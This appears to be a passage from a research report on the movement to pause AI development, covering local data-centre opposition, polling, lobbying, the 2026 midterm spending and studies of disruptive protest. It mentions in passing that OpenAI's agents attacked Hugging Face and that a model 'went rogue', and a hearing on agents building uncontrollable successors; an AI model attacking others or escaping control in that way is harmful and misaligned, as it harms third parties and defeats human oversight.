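Opponents have had similar results elsewhere, although the available totals are dated. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American data-centre projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Developers lost $18 billion of these projects and faced delays on the other $46 billion. Data Center Watch counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the following three months.

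These totals overstate how much opponents have held back AI. They are based on the spending that developers announced, which might never have happened in full. Shortages of electricity or money, rather than opposition, can also delay a project that residents oppose. Many data centres serve ordinary business computing rather than the training of frontier models, so cancelling one may have no effect on what the leading AI companies can train.

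A blocked company can also build somewhere else. The people of Peculiar lose nothing if Diode Ventures finds another town, but the refusals help a pause campaign only if they leave AI companies with less computing power overall or make them wait longer for it. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to follow each rejected project and record whether the developer replaced it, how much later, and who used the chips.

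## Does public support for a pause become pressure on politicians?

Public support for a pause has so far put only a little pressure on politicians. Large majorities in the United States and Britain tell pollsters that companies should develop AI more slowly or prove that it is safe first, but few voters choose a candidate mainly because of AI. After the security incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026, voters paid more attention, many people volunteered for PauseAI and members of Congress asked for briefings. Candidates who attacked technology companies did well in the American elections that November, but they complained mostly about data centres, jobs and the power of billionaires, and much less about the training of new models.

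### What people tell pollsters

Pollsters have asked about slowing AI down, requiring proof of safety and banning AI outright, and the answers differ with the question. In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between safety rules and faster AI development. Two campaign groups also commissioned polls that year, the Future of Life Institute in the United States and ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies against superintelligence, in Britain.

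*The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, reports two newer American results, one from a national poll on slowing or stopping AI and the other from David Shor, a Democratic pollster. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports a result from NBC's exit poll of people who voted in November 2026.

| Poll | Question, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|
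| Gallup, US, 3,128 adults, spring 2025 | Should the government keep AI safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first? | 80% keep the rules, 9% speed |
| YouGov for ControlAI, Britain, 2,344 adults, January 2025 | Should developers have to prove that their systems are safe before release? | 87% yes |
| The same YouGov poll | Should the law ban the development of AI smarter than humans? | 60% yes |
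| Future of Life Institute, US, 2,000 adults, autumn 2025 | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| National poll relayed by thezvi, US, 2026 | Should AI development slow down or stop? | "Nearly 8 in 10" yes |
| Shor, US, 2026 | How likely is it that AI could threaten humanity's survival? | 64% very or somewhat likely |
| NBC exit poll, US, November 2026 | Will AI do society more harm than good? | Two-thirds more harm |

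The two YouGov results show most clearly how support depends on the question, because the same people answered both. Support fell by 27 points when the proposal changed from a safety test to a ban. Gallup's question is even easier to agree with, since it presents slower development as a possible drawback of ensuring safety rather than as the aim. A politician could satisfy most of the 80% who agreed with it by passing a testing law that never stopped a training run.

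Some poll results also combine people who want different things. If 55 people in 100 want AI to slow down and 23 want it to stop, a pollster can truthfully report that 78% want it to slow down or stop, but only 23 have asked for anything like a pause. thezvi learned of the national poll from a social-media post by the betting site Polymarket, which did not name the pollster or give separate figures for slowing and stopping. The Future of Life Institute's 64% also includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it is safe and people who never would. Combining these two groups matters less for PauseAI, whose proposal would let development resume after proof of safety.

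Shor's question about survival contains both "likely" and "could", so someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone might reasonably agree that it is likely that AI could be a threat. His 64% therefore doesn't mean that most Americans expect extinction. The polls consistently show that very few people want AI companies to go as fast as they can. They are much weaker evidence that a majority would still support a pause after hearing opponents describe its downsides.

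### How much voters care

A voter may want a pause and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. Politicians can ignore such a voter's views on AI without losing their vote, so how highly voters rank AI among their concerns matters as much as the majorities in the table.

Shor found that AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. thezvi welcomes the shift in opinion but says the issue's salience is still low, and doubts that the change would look as dramatic after adjusting for salience.

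Voters had other priorities on election day too. In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). About four in ten said they wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to President Trump.

Data centres are the part of the AI debate closest to voters' daily lives. CBS News reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. This gives pause campaigners a large potential audience, but they must still explain why someone who opposes a local data centre should also care about the AI it runs.

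### PauseAI's missing constituency

PauseAI thinks low salience is the main obstacle to a pause. Its leaders ask people to imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on existential risk and more or less believes it. She still does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry her government is courting, and none of her voters has written to her about the danger. If hundreds of them had been writing for six months, the same briefing might persuade her to act.

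Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, compares a politician's position to choosing a restaurant for a date. If a crowded restaurant turns out to be bad, nobody blames the person who picked it. Picking an empty one is riskier, even if the food is better. PauseAI hopes to make concern about AI visible enough that a politician can share it without standing out.

PauseAI's one real example is Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green member of the European Parliament. The group says that she agreed with its position around the time of its Brussels conference in February 2026 but told campaigners she could not act without public support. PauseAI also gives a milder version, in which she asked for more public support. This is weak evidence either way, because it is one conversation reported by the campaigners. Telling visitors to win over the public is also a polite way for a politician to decline.

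Field experiments on American state legislators support the idea that constituents' opinions influence how politicians vote. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico residents about a spending proposal and sent district results to a randomly chosen half of the state's House members. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to phone randomly chosen legislators about a bill against bullying in schools. The calls raised the chance that a legislator would support the bill by about 12 percentage points.

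Both experiments concerned proposals already before the legislature, and neither proposal threatened a rich industry. A call about an AI pause would usually reach a politician with no bill to vote on. But the New Mexico result suggests a cheap tactic for campaigners, which is to send politicians a good local poll. Politicians may not know that most of their own voters want slower AI development, so the poll might help even if those voters never write.

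PauseAI has also begun to organise letters, and has built a tool that lets people email their representatives in under a minute. Its first campaign with the tool produced thousands of emails across fourteen countries. If there were 5,000 emails, split equally, each country would have received about 360, or roughly one for every two members of a parliament the size of Britain's. PauseAI's British branch hopes eventually to have 20 volunteers in every constituency, or 13,000 in total.

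The group concedes that governments agreed to earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. It argues that an AI moratorium needs one because companies and governments have far more to gain from continuing. This is a reasonable reply, but it implies that the constituency would have to be unusually large.

### Can experts persuade lawmakers without voters?

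ControlAI offers a partial test, because it relies heavily on briefing politicians. Between late 2024 and May 2025, one of its staff briefed more than 70 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Few voters treated AI as a leading concern at the time, so a good briefing can evidently persuade politicians to take a public position.

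But signing a statement is easy for a politician, and the British government still had no frontier AI bill on its list in September 2026. ControlAI's results therefore fit PauseAI's argument better than they first appear to. Briefings can win politicians' agreement without public pressure, which may matter only when a government has to use parliamentary time and annoy an industry. Nobody can tell from this record whether more letters from voters would have produced a bill.

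American lawmakers became easier to reach after the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, but about six members of Congress came to a Washington meeting planned with only one representative, according to an Intelligencer report that thezvi quotes. They urgently asked how much time was left and what they should do.

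Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, was already convinced of the danger after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. As far as thezvi reports, neither voters' letters nor a protest persuaded him. The book seems to have prepared him to react when the news came.

A Senate subcommittee also held a hearing on rogue AI agents. An observer who blogs as Tenobrus was impressed that senators of both parties understood why AI systems that build their successors might become uncontrollable. One senator asked whether Congress should ban such self-improvement. Tenobrus already shared the witnesses' worries and may have interpreted the senators' remarks generously, and asking a question at a hearing doesn't commit a senator to vote for a ban. Still, such a ban is closer to a pause than anything the British Parliament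 discussed that summer.

The first bills came too quickly for a public campaign to have caused them. The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION* dates the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face to 21 July. Two days later, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the attack as his reason. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, the same day. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, with about 1,300 signatures, followed on 28 July.

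The Stanford Review tells this story to accuse people linked to effective altruism, a movement that includes many funders of AI safety work, of engineering the demand for a slowdown. It notes that Lieu and Obernolte had both taken donations from Anthropic. But by its own dates, the bills came before the letter. Obernolte could move in two days partly because he already had a text to amend, which is a point in favour of insider work.

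Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reported that even Trump responded to the attack and the employees' letter by suggesting further controls on AI. By the end of September he had settled for a voluntary agreement with the companies. PauseAI would predict roughly this outcome, because it thinks an event creates an opening for regulation but leads only to weak measures without sustained pressure. The outcome would also make sense if Trump opposed regulation and knew that public attention would fade.

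### What brings in volunteers?

People sign up faster in response to bad news than in response to campaigning. PauseAI had about 200 volunteer applications a month in the first half of 2026, or nearly 50 a week. In the week of Coxon's warning there were 681 sign-ups, according to the Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva republished. That is around fourteen times the earlier weekly rate.

Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said that handing out leaflets outside Brixton tube station in London was the easiest leafleting the group had ever done, because people came up to talk every few minutes. Many were worried about schoolchildren learning to think less or colleagues doing sloppy work. He heard about AI "killing everyone" more often from young people.

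Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity, told the same reporter that its supporter list had also grown, from 400 to 4,000, as it campaigned on data centres. Most of its new supporters may have no opinion on superintelligence. A general rise in worry about AI could bring recruits to several movements at once, so PauseAI's growth doesn't show that its particular message is spreading.

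People who apply to volunteer also don't always end up volunteering. PauseAI said in mid-2026 that newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in, and that its money would run out in October. The group had spent less than $600,000 in three years. If it could not call back most of the 681 people who applied in one week, their interest may have faded, as attention does after most protests.

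PauseAI's approach is to train organisers who then train others, so that capacity grows with demand. Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi, supports the emphasis on personal ties. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to have organising experience and friends taking part. People who join PauseAI alone after reading a frightening headline lack both advantages unless a local group finds them quickly.

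### Does protest attendance double every seven months?

PauseAI's British branch says attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months, though it calls the growth "very" roughly exponential. Only three crowd counts are available to check this: about 20 people in London in May 2024, a few dozen in summer 2025 and about 300 in February 2026.

The first and last counts imply that attendance grew fifteenfold in 21 months, doubling every five and a half months on average. If the summer crowd was 40, attendance doubled about every three months from then until February. But PauseAI shared the February march with Pull the Plug and other groups, and says that it and Pull the Plug had equal numbers there. If only 150 of the marchers are counted for PauseAI, its attendance doubled every seven months. The group's estimate is therefore possible, but so are much faster rates, and bad weather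 on the day of a single march could have changed all of these figures.

If attendance doubles every seven months, as claimed, it should have grown from 300 at the February 2026 march to about 730 in November. Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds" at the November march, which is consistent with that number but also with no growth. In February PauseAI quoted Miller as saying that every protest it held was bigger than the last. Independent head counts at each march would let outsiders check the growth.

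The branch also imagines a march of a million people after an AI catastrophe. Steady doubling from 300 would take nearly seven years to reach a million, around the end of 2032. Campaigners who expect superintelligence well before then are counting on a sudden jump, and on earlier growth to give them enough organisers to handle it.

The polls suggest that a majority already worry about superhuman AI, so most people who stay home from protests probably lack a reason to think marching would help. This also weakens the growth claim, which relies on a theory from PauseAI's British branch that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying, and that progress in AI will push more people past that point.

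### The midterm elections of November 2026

AI companies and their critics gave politicians a more familiar reason to care about AI by spending heavily on the midterms, the congressional elections halfway through a president's term. They worked mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and Anthropic is among its funders, so both sides had funding from the AI industry. The two groups also disagreed over whether Congress should override state AI laws, but neither was campaigning for a pause.

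| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected, in the count by NDTV Profit | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Largest known contest | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The primaries are better evidence, because voters there choose between candidates of the same party, so a national swing between parties cannot decide the result. Leading the Future put $27.38 million into primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

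Bores, who wrote New York State's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. His defeat showed other politicians that regulating AI could attract expensive opposition, but it also mobilised people who wanted regulation. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics in response to hostility from both parties.

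Democrats won control of Congress in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes several winners who had campaigned against data centres, including Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote a state AI law, won House seats with help from Public First. Voters in 43 cities approved limits on data centres, according to NDTV Profit.

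The industry's worst defeat was in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost. NDTV Profit gives a lower figure of more than $4.1 million. Either amount is large for a seat Republicans would normally expect to hold without help.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. That may well be right, but the Democrats had other advantages. A president's party usually loses seats in the midterms. The Straits Times' *US midterms* also reports anger about the cost of living and the war in Iran, and CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) treats the result as a referendum on Trump.

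The defeats of AI-funded candidates fit this broader explanation. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including several whom Public First had supported because they favoured stricter rules. If Republicans on both sides of the AI dispute lost, being Republican probably hurt them more than their position on AI did.

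In another widely shared result, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. This result also needs careful reading, because the crypto industry supplied about two-thirds of that money. The industry spent $64 million against Brown alone, so his victory is at least as much a defeat for crypto as for AI.

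Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing Democrats who campaigned on AI or data centres with Democrats in similar districts who did not. The comparison would be imperfect, because candidates choose issues they expect to be popular locally. Until someone does this, the best evidence of an electoral effect may be that politicians now act as if there is one. Casar called the results an "early tremor" of a larger upheaval over AI. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech to attack technology executives who build bunkers while warning of human extinction.

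Some politicians who took the industry's money still disagreed with it. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. He then backed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails".

These positions are still far from a pause. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats cannot pass it without Republican support, and a president can veto it. An industry that wants no law has to block it at only one of these stages. Campaigners for a pause will therefore need Republican senators to hear from their own voters, which is harder if those voters come to see opposition to AI companies as a Democratic cause.

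## Do disruptive tactics help or hurt?

Disruptive protesters usually make themselves less popular, and sometimes their cause too. They may make moderate groups in the same movement look better by comparison, but a large French experiment found no such benefit. No published experiment appears to have tested how people react to disruptive protest against AI, so the evidence comes mostly from climate and animal rights campaigns. The risks of disruption currently look larger than the gains for groups as small and little known as those that want to pause AI.

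### The activist's dilemma

A few dozen people who march peacefully may get no news coverage, but if they block a motorway they will probably be on television and annoy many of the viewers. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) named this trade-off in *The activist's dilemma*. They call a protest action extreme if people see it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Such actions can pressure institutions and make a movement better known, but they tend to reduce its popular support.

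The three researchers ran six experiments with 3,399 participants, according to the psychology site Psyciencia. They varied how extreme a movement's protests were and asked people how much they supported the movement. The extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalising property. The movements came from both left and right, including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its members used more extreme actions, and their own politics made little difference. The results suggest that people judged the actions immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement and so identified with it less.

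In five of the six experiments, people who disliked the extreme actions also supported the movement's central cause less. This is more worrying for a pause campaign than dislike of the protesters themselves. A driver stuck behind a climate blockade may want the protesters in jail and still favour a carbon tax, and a pause campaign can likewise survive being disliked if voters still want a pause.

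Later experiments have had mixed results on whether disruptive tactics reduce support for the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 British adults. Participants read about climate activists who either held placards at a peaceful rally or blockaded and spray-painted property. The extreme tactics turned people against the activists, but Nylund found no evidence that they reduced support for the wider climate movement or for climate action. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) likewise found that people disliked obstructive climate protests but did not significantly change their minds about the goals.

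*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, used a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. It compared a control group with people who learned about one of four actions: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the reductions were larger for more extreme actions.

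Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. A study of 511 people can easily miss a small drop in support that a study of 8,001 would detect, so Nylund's result doesn't rule one out. The safest reading is that disruptive tactics lower the public's opinion of the protesters much more than its support for their goal, but that support for the goal sometimes falls too.

### Is the extra attention worth it?

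James Ozden, who has studied Just Stop Oil's climate protests, thinks these experiments leave out the main advantage of disruption. His critique of *Feinberg et al., 2020* points out that everyone in an experiment sees the protest, whereas most people never hear about a peaceful march. Suppose 10,000 people hear about a march and it persuades 5% of them, or 500 people. A blockade that reaches a million people and persuades 1% would win over 10,000.

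Ozden's argument works only if the blockade persuades more people than it puts off. Otherwise, more attention increases the loss. If the blockade reaches a million people and the cause loses the support of 1% of them, it loses 10,000 supporters. In the French experiment, support for climate policies fell below its level in the control group. Wider coverage of those protests would have done more harm, unless it also helped in some way that a survey taken straight afterwards could not detect.

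Studies of real protests have found more favourable effects from disruption. Commons Library's *Disruptive protest tactics helpful or harmful* cites research by Kenward and Brick, which found that Extinction Rebellion's disruptive protests in 2019 strengthened environmental attitudes in Britain. In Germany, Brehm and Gruhl found that climate concern rose by about 1.2 percentage points after similar protests. These studies include the effect of news coverage, but other events may have contributed to these changes.

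Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, a review of evidence on protests for animals, concludes that disruption can quickly worsen public attitudes but that the effect may be temporary. A campaign that needs attention for several years might accept a few weeks of lower public support, but one that disrupts something every month would give people less time to forget.

A cause gains less from publicity when it already has plenty of attention. In early 2025 few people were discussing a pause, and a blockade might have introduced the idea to some who hadn't heard of it. By September 2026 the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation had put the dangers of AI in the news without protesters' help, which makes it harder to justify losing public goodwill for more coverage.

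### Can radicals make moderates more popular?

A movement may benefit from disruption even if the people who do it become unpopular. Someone who sees activists smashing windows may decide that the people with petitions are more reasonable. But the same person might conclude that the whole movement is dangerous. Researchers call either change a radical flank effect, because the radicals on a movement's flank have changed how people see its moderates.

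In two experiments, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, found that radical tactics can make the moderate groups in a movement more popular. This is consistent with Willer and Feinberg's earlier work on the activist's dilemma, which found that such tactics can make the group that uses them less popular.

In the first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about an animal-rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that its activists blocked traffic, covered meat trucks in blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second group that held demonstrations with singing and speeches. On a seven-point scale, average support for the second group was 5.25 among people who had read about the radical tactics and 5.01 among the rest.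 Average support for the first group was 2.99 with radical tactics and 3.94 without them, so the tactics reduced support for the group using them by about four times as much as they raised support for the other group.

The second experiment tested how 1,656 people reacted to climate groups. The radical group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group was 73 out of 100 when the other group was radical and 69 when it was not. People were also slightly more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly. Neither experiment found that radical tactics reduced support for the wider cause.

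Simpson and colleagues also varied what the first group demanded. An extreme demand made that group less popular but barely increased support for the moderates. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban will not be enough to make PauseAI look moderate, and only disruptive behaviour would do that.

The design probably favoured a positive result, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made the contrast obvious. In real life, someone might see a blockade in March and meet a petitioner in June, and by then may remember only that people from that movement block roads.

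*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) studied a Just Stop Oil campaign on the M25, the motorway around London. For five days in November 2022, activists climbed the gantries over the road to stop traffic. The polling company YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people just before and just after the protests. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. Social Change Lab, which ran the study, reported that overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

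The UN climate summit COP27 overlapped with the protests, and people who followed it may have heard more about both organisations. Social Change Lab replies that, if so, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil should also have become more supportive of climate policies, and they had not. This answer is fair but incomplete, because people were not randomly assigned to hear about the blockade. The survey also asked about both organisations together, which could have sharpened the contrast between them.

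| Study | People | Effect on support for the cause | Effect on support for moderates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues, six experiments | 3,399 | Lower in five of the six | – |
| Simpson and colleagues, two experiments | 2,772 | No fall found | Higher |
| Ostarek and colleagues, survey before and after a blockade | 1,415 | No significant link | Higher |
| Nylund and colleagues, in Anthropocene Magazine, two studies | 689 | No fall found | – |
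| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, one experiment | 8,001 | Lower | No increase found |

The French experiment found no benefit to a more moderate climate group. It was nearly three times as large as Simpson's two experiments combined, and Simpson worked on both studies with positive results. Those results could still hold in Britain and the United States, but campaigners should not rely on them.

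Even the favourable studies found increased support for moderate organisations, but not for their policies. In the M25 survey, the link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for climate policies was slightly negative, though small enough to be due to chance. The survey also found signs of polarisation. As they heard about the blockade, people who already felt close to Friends of the Earth tended to support climate policies more, while those who felt distant from the group tended to support them less. A radical wing could therefore help PauseAI recruit members without making a pause more likely.

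### When the public can tell the groups apart

Moderates are most likely to benefit from radicals when the public knows both groups and sees them as separate. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, or turn into a loss, if opponents persuade people that the moderates and the radicals are the same group. Moderates can try to prevent this by openly rejecting the radicals' methods. Social Change Lab says the benefit may be greatest in large movements, where the two groups are easier to tell apart.

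The AI campaigns do not yet meet these conditions. In the M25 survey, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and half already supported Friends of the Earth. Stop AI and PauseAI are far less well known, their names are easy to mix up, and some of Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI. Most people who read about a blockade of an AI company would have no moderate group to compare it with, so they might base their first impression of everyone who wants to stop AI on the blockade.

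### The blockade of OpenAI

In Stop AI's best-known blockade, on 22 February 2025, members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026), police told them they could continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away. Prosecutors said they refused to move, and officers cut the chain.

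One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, became the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyers argued necessity, the defence that someone broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who had signed the 2023 open letter, testified for her. In June 2026 the jury rejected the defence and found her guilty of four misdemeanours, including trespassing and unlawful assembly. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge later cited free speech in dismissing the charge of interfering with a business.

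The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She reported to jail in August. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*, relaying a Guardian report, says supporters believed she was the first person imprisoned over a protest against AI. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, suggested she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk".

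Rosa Parks broke the segregation rule she was protesting against, while Kaufmyn broke a trespass law that almost everyone accepts. The bus boycott that followed Parks's arrest cost the bus company much of its income, but the blockade cost OpenAI very little. It took place on a Saturday, and AI companies train their models in data centres that may be hundreds of miles from the office, so locking the doors in San Francisco does not interrupt training.

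The blockade therefore had to work through publicity, and it drew some. In November 2025, someone from the public defender's office served Sam Altman with a subpoena in the Stop AI case while he was on stage at a public event. At the trial, a leading AI scientist explained at length to the jury why he feared the technology. The jurors still convicted the defendant, and only about 20 people came to the press conference after the sentencing. Gazetteer SF reported that Stop AI had struggled to gain traction in the city despite growing public anger about AI.

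Kaufmyn said Stop AI had begun to shift its attention from company executives to City Hall, because legislators "need to stop those companies". The change is sensible and brings the group closer to what PauseAI was already doing, but San Francisco's supervisors have no obvious power to stop OpenAI from training models elsewhere.

Of the four actions in the French experiment, the occupation of an office building is the closest to this blockade. It was milder than blocking trains or damaging infrastructure, so the loss of support would probably be smaller too. The chained door inconvenienced OpenAI and hardly anyone else. Blocking a bridge or a hospital's power supply would probably cause much more anger.

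### Hunger strikes and interrupted dinners

A hunger strike attracts attention without stopping anyone from getting to work. It mainly harms the striker, so it does not clearly count as extreme in Feinberg and colleagues' sense.

The two hunger strikes of September 2025 won little from the companies. Pi and colleagues found no response from Anthropic to Guido Reichstadter, and Demis Hassabis did not make the declaration Michaël Trazzi wanted from Google DeepMind. Trazzi's strike may have helped prompt the question about a collective pause that Hassabis answered in January 2026, but the interviewer could easily have thought of it without him.

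The London strike had a clearer effect on the campaigners themselves, since Stop the AI Race grew out of it. A hunger strike can also move people who would dislike a blockade, because it shows that the striker is willing to suffer for a belief. But the tactic is hard to repeat, because a company that waits out one strike learns that it can wait out the next, and each striker risks lasting damage to their health.

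When four Pull the Plug activists interrupted a technology-industry dinner in September 2026, they disrupted only the people the group opposes. They didn't need to block a road or gather a large crowd. None of the experiments tested an interrupted private event, so they give little idea of how the public would react to one. The interruption may also make executives who already have doubts about the race to build AI less willing to share them with the activists.

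These tactics are also milder than those in the best-known experiments, where activists threw stones or covered trucks in blood. We can't assume that a hunger strike or a noisy dinner does the same damage. Such mild tactics may have little effect either way, because few people hear about them.

### Threats and violence

Violence, unlike blocking a door, can kill people, and it is wrong whether or not it works. It is also likely to fail. Omar Wasow's research on the 1960s suggests that violent protests reduced votes for the party the protesters preferred. All the main pause campaigns reject violence, but two episodes have linked their cause to fears of it.

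In late 2025, one of Stop AI's leaders said that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder, had punched him during a disagreement about the organisation. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who disappeared a few days later. Other members feared he might attack OpenAI, so they warned the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack took place. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

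Stop AI acted responsibly by raising the alarm, even though doing so was bound to damage its reputation. OpenAI staff now had reason to see the people outside their office as a possible danger, which made it harder for peaceful protesters to start a conversation with them.

The second episode was an actual attack. At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, which the company said he had threatened to burn down. The charges against him included attempted murder and arson, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026).

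Reporters linked the attack to the cause because the suspect had written online about AI causing human extinction. His motive may have been more complicated. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that new details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July. No court had yet decided whether he was guilty.

PauseAI condemned the attack and said the man was not one of its activists. He had joined its public server on Discord, a chat service, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. When he wrote in one that it was "time to actually act", a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI banned him after the attack. Stop AI also said it did not condone any violence, as quoted in The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*.

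These statements did not stop news coverage from linking PauseAI to the attack. The Decoder first described the suspect as likely a follower of the group and added PauseAI's denial in a later update. Anyone who saw only the earlier version would have connected a lawful organisation with a firebombing because of 34 chat messages. Such an association could turn a radical flank effect negative, and PauseAI could do little to prevent it because anyone can join a public chat server.

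After the firebombing, Altman asked people in the AI industry to calm their rhetoric and have "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally". The remark grouped harsh rhetoric with a firebombing, which does not help critics who have only used words. He also wrote that people's fear of AI was valid.

PauseAI argues that peaceful campaigns make violence less likely, because frightened people who have no lawful way to act may end up acting alone. Critics can reply that constant warnings of extinction help cause that fear. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured either. The suspect posted only 34 messages on PauseAI's server in two years, which is hardly the kind of involvement that PauseAI says protects people, so the case doesn't settle the question.

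No one appears to have polled the public before and after the attack to see whether it changed opinions about a pause. PauseAI received a record number of new volunteers five months later, so it could evidently still recruit. But recruits are unusual people, and the attack may have put off many others who never considered joining.

Companies may respond to threats by watching all their critics more closely. In September 2026, Krištopaitytė reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic was building a way to monitor activism against AI. If this unconfirmed report is right, people who have only signed petitions could come under the same scrutiny as those who block doors.

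### Why PauseAI stays within the law

PauseAI has lost some committed members over its rule against lawbreaking, and small legal marches rarely make national news. But the rule suits a group that asks politicians to sign letters and sponsor debates. Fewer politicians might have signed its letter to DeepMind if the organisers had been awaiting trial.

The rule also makes sense whether radical flank effects help or hurt moderates, because in both cases PauseAI does better by staying legal and saying clearly how its methods differ from Stop AI's. If Stop AI's blockades make moderate groups look reasonable, PauseAI benefits without breaking any law itself. It needs as much distance from the blockades as it can get if they make the whole movement look dangerous.

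This reasoning doesn't settle what Stop AI should do. Its members could argue that moderates can't benefit from the contrast unless someone is the radical wing, and that they are willing to become less popular and spend a few days in jail to fill that role. Their case would be stronger if most people already knew of a moderate group that wanted to pause AI and could tell it apart from Stop AI.

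## Should a campaign demand a full pause or smaller steps, and with which allies?

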